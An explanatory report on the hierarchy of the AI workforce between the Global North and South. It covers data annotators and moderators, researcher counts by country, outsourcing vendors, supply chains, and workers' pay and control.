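# Global North and Global South Hierarchies in the AI Workforce

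## What data work is and who does it in building AI

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from examples, and people have to gather, label and check a large share of them. Researchers call this labour data work. It includes annotation, which means attaching labels or judgements to data used to train or test a model, and content moderation, which means reviewing posts, images or model outputs against a set of rules. Data workers seldom work for the company that sells the finished system, known as the lead firm. Lead firms buy most of their data work from outside companies, or vendors, many of which recruit in low-wage countries. Well-paid researchers and engineers, mostly in a few rich countries and China, therefore depend on annotators and moderators in places such as Kenya, Madagascar, the Philippines and Venezuela, who earn far less and have little say over the work.

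Scholars disagree about whether all content moderation counts as data work. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) excludes social media moderators whose decisions never feed an AI system. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency, includes them. The wider definition is more useful for understanding the labour market, since outsourcing firms often sell both moderation and other data work.

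Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *Where does AI come from?*, sort data work by function. Preparation comes before a system's release. For example, workers record phrases for a voice assistant and then note each speaker's tone and mood. Verification comes after release, when workers check whether search results match what users asked for. They use the term "impersonation" for cases where a person does part of a job that customers believe software is doing.

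### From a street image to a driving model

Data work includes preparing images, such as a photograph of a busy junction, to help train self-driving cars. Muldoon and colleagues watched this kind of work in April and May 2023 at Sama, an outsourcing firm with centres in Nairobi, Kenya, and Gulu, Uganda, and spoke to workers and managers there. They describe the work as a sequence of steps but warn that real projects often return to earlier ones.

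The image usually comes from the client. A car maker or one of its suppliers records road footage or buys it. Cameras produce far more footage than anyone can afford to label, so engineers or vendor staff use software to help thin it out. They keep frames with good light and a clear view, and search hours of empty-road footage for the few moments that could be useful for training a model. This step is called curation, and platform workers rarely take part in it.

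An annotator then labels the frame, which takes more time than any other step. Depending on the client's order, she draws a rectangle around each car and pedestrian, traces their outlines, or marks the exact edges between road, kerb and cyclist. Some projects use three-dimensional laser scans, and Sama ranked labelling these among its hardest tasks.

A quality analyst looks for missed objects, wrong labels and vehicles that appear to head the wrong way, and a supervisor checks the analysts. Sama's projects had to reach at least 95% accuracy, and some clients in the car industry wanted 98% or 99%. Clients also ran their own audits and sent poor work back. When the instructions did not settle a case, the quality team asked the client to decide.

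The finished labels go back to the client, whose engineers train the model, usually without the vendor's involvement. During testing, they compare the model's predictions with known answers. Annotators may return at this point to correct the model's mistakes, and their corrections become new training data.

Several companies can stand between a car maker and the people who annotate its data. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) draws on interviews with staff at a car maker, at suppliers that deliver sensors directly to such firms, and at second-tier suppliers, one of which specialised in annotation. Saeeda (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, studied how labelling errors spread along this chain, where the company that discovers a mistake may be several contracts away from the person who made it.

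Anthropic's 2026 system card (a technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the raw material as public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. Further training then turns a raw model into a chatbot, and data workers contribute at this stage, some by writing example answers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), describes a project at Mercor, an American seller of training data. Several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Other workers reviewed the results. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client".

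Some data workers read two chatbot answers to the same question and pick the better one. Engineers commonly train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with that model. Workers also try to provoke harmful answers from the chatbot before its release. Anthropic says it engages people through data-work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

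### The layers of the workforce

The table sets out the usual arrangement. Individual companies depart from it, above all in the lower rows.

| Layer | Usual employer | Usual contract | Power over the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Lead firm or research institute | Salaried post | Decide what a model should learn and how |
| Engineers | Lead firm or technical supplier | Salaried post | Prepare the data flow, train and test the model |
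| Product and programme managers | Lead firm | Salaried post | Set purpose, budget and deadlines |
| Vendor managers | Lead firm | Salaried post, sometimes a contractor | Choose vendors, pass on instructions, audit results |
| Quality reviewers | Vendor | Employment, or self-employment on a platform | Accept, correct or reject labels under the client's rules |
| Annotators | Vendor | Short-term employment, or self-employment by the task | Judge single items; little control over rules, pace or price |
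| Content moderators | Vendor | Mostly short-term employment | Apply the client's policy to single items |

At Sama, many quality reviewers were former annotators with a record of accuracy, and they received a small raise for the extra responsibility. They could reject a colleague's work but could not change the standard they applied to it. Quality reviews can still determine how much people earn and whether they get work. In the research project behind *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), an annotator lost a bonus when a reviewer fixed an error, and the reviewer gained one for fixing it. In the project described in *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), which labelled personal information in several languages, candidates needed a quality score of 85% to start. Managers then used ongoing checks to decide who should get more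 tasks, be retrained or be removed from the project.

Contracts are shorter towards the bottom of the table. Workers in Africa and Asia told GIZ's researchers about contracts of less than six months. In Kenya, some employers timed contracts to end before workers qualified for regular employment benefits. A few annotators work inside lead firms, often on sensitive data or on a pilot that helps engineers write instructions for a vendor. Muldoon and colleagues write that these teams stay small because annotation takes many hours and full-time staff in the United States or Europe cost more.

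### Outsourcing firms and platforms

A business process outsourcing (BPO) firm does routine work for other companies using its own supervised staff, often in an office. Many BPO firms began with call centres or bookkeeping, while others, like Sama, specialised in data for AI. A data-work platform is a website that distributes tasks to registered workers, whom it usually treats as self-employed.

WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* points out that platform workers have to look for tasks and earn nothing while they look. Platform clients can refuse to pay for work they judge poor. Staff at business process outsourcing (BPO) firms get their tasks from their employer and often earn by the hour, though their pay is also frequently very low. They can take questions to a manager, but the same managers watch them closely. GIZ describes team leaders, quality auditors and client-facing supervisors above a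 single annotator.

Clients who use a platform can get many workers quickly and cheaply, but they must usually write the instructions and check quality themselves, and they cannot easily send bad work back. A BPO firm costs more, but it trains a stable team, keeps confidential data inside a secure building and corrects whole batches on request. A large client can also hire several BPO firms, rank them against one another and reward the best performer. Workers who share a building and meet every day can organise a strike or a picket more easily than platform workers can.

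Many vendors now mix the two models. Tubaro and colleagues note that Clickworker and Appen, which started as open marketplaces, increasingly recruit, train and supervise groups of workers for particular clients. Microsoft runs its own platform, the Universal Human Resource System, staffed by workers from outside vendors. In September 2025, Uber began a trial offering data labelling and similar tasks to its drivers in 12 Indian cities.

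### From Mechanical Turk to chatbots

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where clients pay as little as a few cents for a small task, set the pattern for data work in the mid-2000s. It supplied the labour for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures that more than 50,000 people labelled by hand. In 2012, a method known as deep learning proved effective on ImageNet. Sama's founder, Leila Janah, meanwhile promoted small digital tasks as a way out of poverty in East Africa. Self-driving cars then created a demand for precise labels that casual workers could not easily meet, and specialised platforms and business process outsourcing (BPO) firms emerged to supply them.

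Chatbots created data work that involves language and judgement. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic found the people who rated answers for its assistant in 2022 through Mechanical Turk and later Upwork, a freelancing site, and all of them lived in the United States. By 2024 Anthropic was leaving recruitment and management to several data-work platforms. More recently, start-ups have begun paying white-collar professionals to teach models the jobs they do themselves, as The Star reported in *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

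### Why nobody knows how many data workers there are

Two large numbers circulate in writing on this subject, 163 million and 435 million. Neither is a count of data workers.

Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021) produced the smaller estimate of the number of online workers, in *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* They listed 351 websites through which clients hire people for work done entirely online. They found the number of registered profiles for 162 of these sites, which totaled 140 million. For the rest, they used a statistical model based on measures of each site's popularity, which added 23 million. They estimated that only about 19 million of these profiles had ever obtained work, and that 5 million had finished ten projects or earned $1,000. The share of active profiles is based on data from the handful of sites that publish it.

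Many people also register on more than one site, and correcting for this reduces the 19 million to about 10 million. The last correction, for accounts that several people share, should raise the total, but the paper's final figure is lower, at 8.5 million. The calculation seems to divide by 1.21 where the paper's method requires multiplying, which would have given about 12 million.

The larger number comes from the World Bank's *Working Without Borders*, by Datta, Chen and colleagues (2023), who give a range and warn that no reliable data exist. Their lower estimate, 154 million, is again based on registrations and leaves out China. Their upper estimate, 435 million, is based on a survey of internet users in 17 low- and middle-income countries. Of the 7,015 people who completed the questionnaire, 956 did online gig work, and the researchers extrapolated from that share to the world. Of the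 435 million, 132.5 million relied on such work as a main activity. The others include people who spend less than ten hours a week on it and earn less than a quarter of their income from it.

Both studies cover designers, translators, programmers and consultants as well as people who tag images. In the World Bank's database, sites devoted to very small tasks make up about a tenth of platforms and a tenth of web traffic. We can't infer from this that a tenth of workers do such tasks, because sites that offer every kind of work draw 39% of the traffic. The groups also differ in pay. Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024), in *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, cite International Labour Organization estimates of $7.60 an hour for online freelancers and $3.30 for data workers.

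Writers often drop this distinction when they cite the figures. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, restate the World Bank's range as "between 150 and 430 million data laborers". Casilli and colleagues themselves refer to 163 million people, although the original study counted profiles.

The figures also miss the employees of BPO firms, because they cover only platforms. Official labour surveys rarely cover platform work, and the platforms treat their own numbers as commercial secrets. The figures that companies do publish cannot be added together because they count different things. Clickworker has reported 4.5 million registered users, while Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) calls engineers and data scientists "only a small fraction" of AI's workforce. This is probably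 right, given the labour that ImageNet alone required, though nobody has measured the fraction.

### What "Global North" and "Global South" mean

"Global North" refers to the richer countries. "Global South" refers to lower- and middle-income countries, many of them former colonies, and GIZ uses it for Africa, South and Southeast Asia and Latin America. The terms don't follow the equator. India, Egypt, the Philippines and Venezuela lie north of it but count as Global South, while Australia lies south of it but counts as Global North. Some writers prefer "Majority World" for the Global South, the term used in *Data Work in Egypt*, because most people live there.

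The terms "Global North" and "Global South" partly reflect who buys online labour and who sells it. Developed countries account for most of the demand, according to the World Bank, but demand is growing faster elsewhere. On one of the largest platforms, job postings from sub-Saharan Africa rose by 130% between 2016 and 2020, compared with 14% for North America.

Not all data workers live in the Global South. Tubaro and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Difallah and colleagues that placed three quarters of Mechanical Turk's workers in the United States. Tubaro and colleagues also collected 908 questionnaires from users of a French platform that recruits only residents of France. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports that American data workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about low wages, unpaid training and dead-end jobs. Vendors can also span both regions. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain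 in Africa* (2025) describes Sama as a San Francisco company, although the annotators Muldoon and colleagues met worked in Kenya and Uganda.

China fits the North-South scheme badly. It has long counted as a middle-income country, yet it has its own lead firms, research laboratories and data workers. Two of the three largest sites in the count by Kässi and colleagues are Chinese, with 23 million profiles each, so Chinese clients may well hire Chinese workers without any foreign buyer. India complicates the scheme in a different way, because it is a centre of annotation that also trains engineers for lead firms at home and abroad. Its outsourcing industry, many graduates and wide use of English have made it a centre for this work. An engineer in a Bangalore research office and an annotator in a small Indian town both belong to the Global South, but the gap between them in pay and authority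 can be as wide as the gap between countries.

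## Where researchers, engineers and data workers are located

There is much better evidence about where researchers work, the best-paid part of the AI workforce, than about data workers, the worst-paid. Researchers' papers list their names and employers, so anyone can look up where they work, but data workers rarely put their names to anything.

Most counts of researchers start from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a yearly meeting that accepted about a quarter of the roughly 21,000 papers it received for 2025. Analysts record where a sample of authors work and where they earned their first degrees, using the location of the degree as a rough guide to where each person comes from.

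### China and the United States employ three quarters of leading researchers

The largest recent study is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They covered more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 and found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) used a sample of 675 researchers and found that the American share in 2019 was more than five times the Chinese share. In the table, the 2019 column comes from Sheehan and Zhuang and the other two from the Carnegie Endowment.

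| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |

Other counts differ by a few points but show the same trend. Sheehan and Zhuang put the 2022 shares at 28% for China and 42% for the United States. The Economist (2026) repeated the analysis for 2025 with a random sample of 600 papers and found 37% for China and 32% for the United States.

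American institutions employ many more leading researchers than American colleges educate as undergraduates. Only 13% of the 2025 authors earned their first degree in the United States. The Economist found that about 35% of the authors working there had a first degree from China, the same share as had one from the United States. Most researchers who move from China to the United States stay. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers who had studied in China and worked at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three worked in other countries.

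Fewer researchers now leave China. Among authors with a Chinese first degree, 69% worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. Ma and Yang attribute this to a booming Chinese job market and tighter American visa rules. Very few American researchers move to China. In 2025, the United States had 30 researchers of Chinese origin for every researcher of American origin in China.

NeurIPS data probably understate the American share of the field. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while leading American companies increasingly keep their research secret. A few analysts have instead examined who is credited on particular models. Of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, although the list included marketing and design staff as well as researchers. The Hoover Institution examined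 356 contributors to the main papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found that more than half had never worked or studied outside China, so China can now staff a leading laboratory largely with people it has trained itself.

### Few leading researchers work in Africa, Latin America or South Asia

About half the world's people live in Africa, Latin America and South Asia, but only 40 of the 5,763 lead authors of papers at NeurIPS 2025 worked there, according to a count by The Economist. Of those 40, 28 worked in India, three each in Brazil, Chile and Colombia, and one each in Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa. Singapore, a city of about six million people, had 157.

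Counting only lead authors could miss researchers who mainly join projects that others run. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by dividing credit for each paper equally among the institutions its authors list. A paper from one Kenyan and three German universities therefore counts as a quarter of a paper for Kenya. The study then groups countries by World Bank income class, with India, Kenya and Egypt in the lower-middle class and Madagascar in the lowest.

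Low-income and lower-middle-income countries together produced about 1% of the NeurIPS 2025 papers whose origin Bakhtiarifard and colleagues could identify, about the same share as in 2019. Over the same period, the share from upper-middle-income countries rose from 8% to 29%, while the share from high-income countries fell. China is an upper-middle-income country and almost certainly accounts for most of the rise.

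The share for ICLR 2026, another major conference, is also about 1%. The main weakness of these figures is that about a fifth of the NeurIPS 2025 papers had no identifiable country. If poorer countries were heavily overrepresented among those papers, the true share would be higher but still small.

The pattern also appears in research on language technology, where local knowledge should matter most. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) sorts researchers on 15 topics by the continent of their institution. South America's share is 0% for every topic, and Africa's is 2% for research on bias and for speech recognition, and 0% for the rest. All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests about 50 researchers per topic, so 2% may well be one person. Researchers on bias, fairness and ethics are more concentrated in Europe and North America (87%) than researchers on the other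 topics (73%).

### India trains more researchers and engineers than it employs at the top

India educates many leading AI researchers but employs few of them. In the 2019 NeurIPS sample, 11% of the researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in India, the same share as for the whole of Europe. Yet India employed only about one in 200 of the lead authors in 2025. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, tracked the movement of AI authors and inventors across 19 countries from 2010 to 2025, and found that India lost many more than it gained for much of that period, though the gap narrowed towards the end.

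India's share of leading researchers has fallen by two percentage points since 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and no Indian institution has entered the ranking of top institutions. South Korea, by contrast, kept 77% of the leading researchers it educated, and two Singaporean universities moved into the top twenty.

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. The country still has a large foreign-trained workforce because of people who moved there years ago. If the decline lasts, fewer Indian graduates will reach the top layer by emigrating, but the figures don't show whether they will find equivalent work at home.

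Engineers are harder to count than researchers because most of them don't publish. Degrees are a rough substitute for publications. According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), India produces more graduates with AI-relevant bachelor's degrees than the United States, and China produces more at both bachelor's and doctoral level. These counts indicate where potential AI engineers study, but not where lead firms hire them or how many end up in ordinary software jobs or data work.

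### Data-work firms across Africa

Africa has almost no authors at the leading conferences, but companies that sell data work operate in most of its countries. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2026), by Jessica Pidoux and colleagues, is the first attempt to map these companies. The team includes academics and five officers of the African Content Moderators Union. The union members listed companies they knew from their own work and collected details from company websites. Their experience mattered because such companies often change their names or describe their business vaguely.

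Pidoux and colleagues identified 17 firms, of which six have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe, one in the Middle East and one in South-East Asia. Ten currently operate in Africa, together covering 43 of its 55 countries. Five of the ten have headquarters in Kenya, Mauritius or South Africa, and the other five in the United States, the United Arab Emirates, France or Spain. Some of the 17, such as Sigma AI and Toloka AI, recruit African workers remotely and have no local office.

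The six African headquarters suggest that foreign firms are not the only ones hiring local workers, contrary to the common picture. Some African companies also compete for this work and presumably keep part of the revenue and some of the management jobs. However, the location of a headquarters doesn't show who owns the firm or how much of the price it keeps.

Pidoux and colleagues conclude that the 17 firms mainly serve North America and Europe, but they had client data for only seven. Hugo and Sigma AI work for technology companies such as Google and Meta, and Africashore works for Lear, an American supplier of car parts. Realm Digital, however, lists the South African companies Standard Bank and Vodacom as clients. A fuller list of the firms' clients might show more African demand.

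The map also lacks reliable worker numbers, so a country with one small office counts as much as Kenya does. It may miss some data work and include offices that do none, because many outsourcing firms call everything they do "call centre services" and employ annotators as "customer service representatives". It grew out of the union's own contacts, so it covers East and West Africa better than the rest of the continent. The map is good evidence that the industry has spread widely across Africa, but not of where most of the workers are.

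### Three flows of data work

Casilli and colleagues made a world map linking data workers to the companies that use their output. They combined their own fieldwork in Venezuela, Brazil, Madagascar and France with earlier studies of other countries and found three main flows.

One flow of work runs from Asia, mainly the Philippines and India, to the West, most often the United States but also Europe. Another runs from Africa to Europe. Workers in Madagascar, Côte d'Ivoire, Cameroon and Senegal supply European companies, and much of the work passes through Morocco and Tunisia, where intermediaries handle administration, technical matters and management for the clients. A secondary route links parts of Africa to the Gulf countries and China. The last flow runs from Latin American countries such as Venezuela, Brazil, Argentina, Colombia and Mexico to North America, with a smaller branch to Europe.

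The arrows on this map show only direction. Nobody has measured how much work or money moves along each route, so the largest is unknown. The African arrow also fits French-speaking countries better than English-speaking ones. Sama's staff in Kenya worked for American clients, moderating Facebook posts and labelling text for OpenAI, so a map of routes from Nairobi would need to show a major one to the United States. The firms that Pidoux and colleagues mapped also serve both North America and Europe. Several of the routes follow old colonial ties, which Casilli and colleagues regard as one influence among others.

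### A ratio to compare countries

Casilli and colleagues propose comparing countries' positions in the supply chain by dividing each country's number of skilled, highly paid technology workers by its number of data workers. Other things being equal, a higher ratio means a better position. They give France as an example of a high ratio but do not calculate the ratio for any country.

A hypothetical country with 200,000 technology workers and 50,000 data workers would have a ratio of technology workers to data workers of 4, while one with 20,000 technology workers and 100,000 data workers would have a ratio of 0.2. Unlike a simple count of data workers, the ratio reflects whether a country also has the better jobs.

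The ratio can rise even when workers are worse off. If a platform expelled half the data workers in the poorer country, that country's ratio would double to 0.4, although nobody there would have a better job and 50,000 people would have lost their income. The ratio also doesn't reflect who employs the engineers. An Indian engineer in the Bangalore office of an American company would raise India's ratio, even if managers in California made all the important decisions.

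The biggest obstacle is the lack of credible counts of data workers. For now, the ratio is less useful as a statistic than as a reminder to look at data workers alongside researchers and engineers in the same country.

### Data workers in France and the United States

France buys data work from Madagascar and also has many data workers of its own. In 2019 it had 23 data-work platforms, more than half of them French, with around 260,000 workers. They mostly do tasks that companies cannot easily send abroad because the work requires knowledge of the French language and French life.

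Casilli and colleagues studied one Paris-based platform, then called FouleFactory, through 909 questionnaires and 90 interviews, mostly with workers. Most of the workers were women, many of them with children, and almost two thirds were between 25 and 44. Two in five had a university degree. More than two thirds used the platform to top up other income, usually from a salaried job, and the women in such jobs more often worked part-time.

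The work was close to a necessity for many users, although the platforms advertised it as an easy way to earn a little extra and take part in new technology. More than one in five users lived below the French poverty line, and people without a job were overrepresented. Women needed the money more because their part-time jobs paid too little, but childcare left them less time to search for better tasks. They were also less likely than men to have a scientific or technical degree or to know people in the industry, so they had fewer chances to move into a better technology job. French workers were the most isolated of the four groups Casilli and colleagues studied and the least likely to help one another in online groups.

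These findings come from one platform, so they may not hold for all 260,000 French workers. Still, they show that a rich country can have its own supply of low-paid data workers. Casilli and colleagues argue that AI companies find such workers wherever a group of people has few good alternatives. That group is much of the population in Venezuela, while in France it is smaller and includes many mothers on low pay.

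The United States also has a large domestic market for data work. Early research on data work was mostly about Americans, because they dominated Amazon's Mechanical Turk. India was a distant second, with 16% of the site's workers in a 2018 paper by Difallah and colleagues. In a 2010 survey of the site by Ross and colleagues, more than two thirds of workers were under 35, and most had another occupation. Slightly more than half of the American workers were women, while most of the Indian workers were men. Indian workers were also more likely to rely on the site as their main source of income.

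Mechanical Turk has since lost ground to competitors, so these figures are weak evidence of who does data work in the United States today. More recent complaints by American data workers to AWU-CWA and TechEquity suggest that living near the lead firms gives workers little protection. An American annotator and a Kenyan one may both be at the bottom of the same supply chain, though their pay and what it buys can differ widely.

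### India and China as buyers and suppliers

According to Casilli and colleagues, most AI producers are in North America and Europe, but a growing number are in China and India. Both countries therefore buy data work as well as supply it, though in very different ways.

China has every layer of the AI workforce at home, from the largest group of leading researchers to data workers. A secondary route for data work, from Africa through the Gulf, suggests that some Chinese companies also buy this work abroad. In that trade, China holds the position usually associated with the Global North.

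India has many engineers and data workers but few leading researchers. At NeurIPS 2025, lead authors working in China outnumbered those working in India 77 to 1. India's data workers serve American and European clients on a large scale, and its own AI companies also need labelled data. The share of data work that goes to domestic buyers is unknown in both India and China, so it is unclear whether data workers there mainly support foreign AI industries or their own.

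## How a task passes from an AI company to a data worker

Tubaro and colleagues describe a worker in France who checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The work was for an American technology company, but it reached the worker through companies in four other countries. The American company used a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website and had a Spanish subcontractor recruit people. A contractor in Italy managed the daily work.

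Other chains are shorter, but in most of them the lead firm passes down instructions, money and much of the risk. It keeps most of the information about the product to itself.

### Specifications and contracts

A project begins with a description of the data, the labels the client wants, the accuracy it expects and the deadline. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of two annotation companies, found that annotators followed the client's requirements in every project the researchers observed. When the researchers asked what "quality" meant, most people said, in one form or another, that it meant doing what the client expects. Managers and annotators generally assumed that the client knew best, because only the client knew the product and the business plan behind it.

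Lead firms publish little about how they choose between vendors. Some evidence comes from Amazon's cloud business, whose customers can hire data workers through vendors that Amazon recommends. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's March 2026 analysis for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, reports that Amazon checks these vendors' cybersecurity, their technology controls and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no indication that Amazon screens them for working conditions. Amazon told SOMO that its supply chain standards, which require safe working conditions, apply to all its suppliers.

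Silva counted at least 30 vendors that sell data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. But many vendors depend on a few large clients, and a single client sometimes provides 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. A large client can therefore threaten to leave if a vendor won't lower its price, and the vendor can rarely afford to lose it. TELUS Digital, one of the larger vendors, has called losing major contracts a serious business risk. Silva relied on company publications, press reports and union statements, so her evidence is more about bargaining power than the exact wording of contracts.

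Still, several terms recur. Vendors promise a level of accuracy and agree to keep the client's identity secret, and they ask much the same of their workers. Many platforms also let clients refuse payment. Silva cites a 2024 Intercept Brasil report that one platform used by Google required workers to give up their right to take legal action as a group.

### Why the layers multiply

Schmidt (2019), in *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data*, studied the companies that labelled road images for car makers in 2018. Labelling every pixel of one image could take a person up to two hours without AI assistance. Scale AI, an American vendor, charged $6.40 per image. Schmidt argues that vendors charging such prices could not pay a Western minimum wage and still make a profit.

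Labeling companies tried to cut costs. Some built software that drafted labels and directed workers to the parts where its output was least certain. They also split images into very small tasks and alternated human checks with automated ones. To find cheaper workers, they translated their instructions into the languages of low-wage regions or passed part of the job to business process outsourcing (BPO) firms in developing countries. Each measure could add another layer of people, software or companies between the client and the person drawing the labels.

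Schmidt uses the term "stacking order" for the way a vendor arranges its human and automated layers. Understand.ai, a German vendor, invested mainly in software and needed fewer workers. It found them among German students and through a supplier in India. Playment, an Indian vendor, put more effort into finding cheap workers and keeping them interested with game-like rewards.

He extended the idea to the global supply chain in *The Planetary Stacking Order of Multilayered Crowd-AI Systems* (2022), which calls the layers "fractal" and "redundant". In a fractal, the same pattern repeats at smaller and smaller scales. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) gives an example, an Indian company it calls Data Futures. The company's head office in Bangalore won annotation projects and outsourced them to six affiliated centres in smaller cities and towns, much as its clients had outsourced them to Bangalore.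 The redundancy comes from competition. Car makers need very similar sets of labelled images but don't share them, so several chains of vendors produce nearly the same labels.

Schmidt's account covers one industry, self-driving cars, at an unusual time. In 2018, well-funded companies were racing to build the cars just as Venezuela's economy was collapsing and many Venezuelans were looking for work online. Low wages mattered a great deal in that case, but lead firms also have other reasons to use vendors, some of which would apply even if wages were the same everywhere.

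One reason to outsource labeling is fluctuating demand. Car makers needed labels in waves, so a permanent workforce would have had little to do for much of the year. A platform with many clients could combine their orders into steady work, but Schmidt found that this often didn't happen. Platforms have little incentive to even out the work because they pay workers only for the tasks they do, and having many workers waiting helps platforms deliver quickly.

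Lead firms also use intermediaries to reach speakers of many languages, whom they would not want to employ themselves. A BPO firm can train people who speak only a regional language and could not use an international platform alone. Companies such as Appen and Clickworker recruit speakers of many dialects for work on voice assistants, often for only a few tasks each.

Vendors also sell management, which lead firms value most for confidential or complicated work. In *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, Ahmad (2026) argues that technology companies use vendors partly to manage uncertainty about how much work they will get for the time they buy, and how good it will be. This uncertainty is greatest in work such as content moderation, where decisions depend on context. Technology companies favour large vendors because those have a reputation to lose and seem more trustworthy.

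### Four ways to buy data work

Lead firms can choose between several kinds of vendor, which take on different parts of an employer's role. On a private platform, the vendor selects and manages the workers, and the client deals only with the vendor. A staffing agency finds workers, but another company directs their work.

| Variant | Who selects and trains workers | Who provides tools and checks quality | Who pays workers | Who loses money when tasks run out |
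|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open platform | Client | Client | Client, through the platform | Workers |
| BPO office | Vendor | Vendor, sometimes with the client's software | Vendor, usually as a wage | Vendor until contracts end, then workers |
| Vendor-managed private platform | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, by the task or the hour | Workers |
| Staffing agency | Agency selects; another company may train | Client or another vendor | Usually the agency | Workers, once the assignment ends |

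Private platforms charge much more than open ones, which is why some experienced clients still use Mechanical Turk. The workers Schmidt interviewed liked the private platforms' clearer instructions, better tools and staff who answered their questions. However, they could not take their scores or qualifications to another platform, so they had to start again if they left.

There is less evidence on staffing agencies. The closest well-documented case is the chain that ended in France, where one company recruited the worker and another managed the work. The categories also overlap. Appen and Clickworker, for example, run their own platforms but also supply workers to Microsoft's platform.

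### Recruitment and training

Recruitment can involve a company that has no further part in the work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the case of Katya (a pseudonym), a former content marketer who had lost work to AI. She saw a LinkedIn post from a company called Crossing Hurdles offering copywriting from $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor, which asked her to do an on-camera interview with an AI system. She thought it looked like a scam and closed the page. Some weeks later, still unemployed, she received an invitation to apply and accepted. Before starting, she had to sign a contract, go through a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

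On the platforms that labelled road images, workers had to complete training before they could see the better-paid tasks. They could advance faster by specialising in one type of task. The operators also sent new work to selected groups so that those groups would improve quickly. This suited clients, who wanted experienced people, but other workers could spend time qualifying for tasks they never received.

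### Control without employment

A lead firm can closely supervise workers it does not employ, mostly through software. Arends (2026) interviewed a Kenyan worker, under the pseudonym Grace, for *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*. Grace worked night shifts at Sama on Meta's AI products until April 2026. She said that Sama tracked only her time and that she did all her tasks in Meta's software. According to her, Meta's system recorded her daily productivity and her bathroom breaks. Neither company responded to Arends's request for comment.

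Ahmad describes similar control over a much larger vendor. In 2020, the technology company Cognizant stopped moderating content for Meta, although leaving was expensive. Bad publicity about its moderation centre in Arizona was one reason. Ahmad argues that Cognizant also saw no chance of moving into more valuable work, because Meta controlled the software and, through it, much of how the moderators were managed. If she is right, even a large vendor has little protection when the client owns the software.

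Deadlines and accuracy targets also reach workers through the vendor's managers. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* describes one manager who had to enforce a quota of 50 tasks a day. He had an hour of breaks in his nine-hour day, while a content moderator in the same study reported breaks of no more than five minutes.

On private platforms, the vendor usually has this power instead of the client. It tracks each worker's accuracy and uses it to decide which tasks the worker sees. According to Schmidt, the most common question among workers in 2018 was why they couldn't see any tasks. They could only guess whether their accuracy was too low, they lacked experience, or the platform had reserved the work for others. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026) notes that efforts to regulate this kind of management by software are still at an early stage in the Global South.

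Vendors check for unauthorised use of AI as well as mistakes. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit them for this, and that several people helping to train OpenAI's models lost their jobs over it.

This arrangement makes it hard to tell who the employer is. Of the 68 respondents to the African survey who said where they had worked, 15 named Facebook or Meta, and four of those 15 named no vendor. When workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have responded that the vendor is the employer.

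### Payment and the end of a project

Workers on open platforms depend on each client to pay them, and they risk late payment, disputes over faulty tools, and no payment. The private platforms in Schmidt's study paid workers every week, which was more reliable, though the amounts were not necessarily higher.

BPO firms owe wages even when a client sends no work, and short contracts limit that cost. In the African survey, 15 of 63 respondents had contracts of less than three months, and 14 of the 15 had worked for Sama. Most respondents whose contracts had been renewed at least three times had also worked there, which suggests that Sama used short contracts for work that continued much longer. A union distributed the survey and most respondents had already lost their jobs, so these proportions may not hold for the whole industry.

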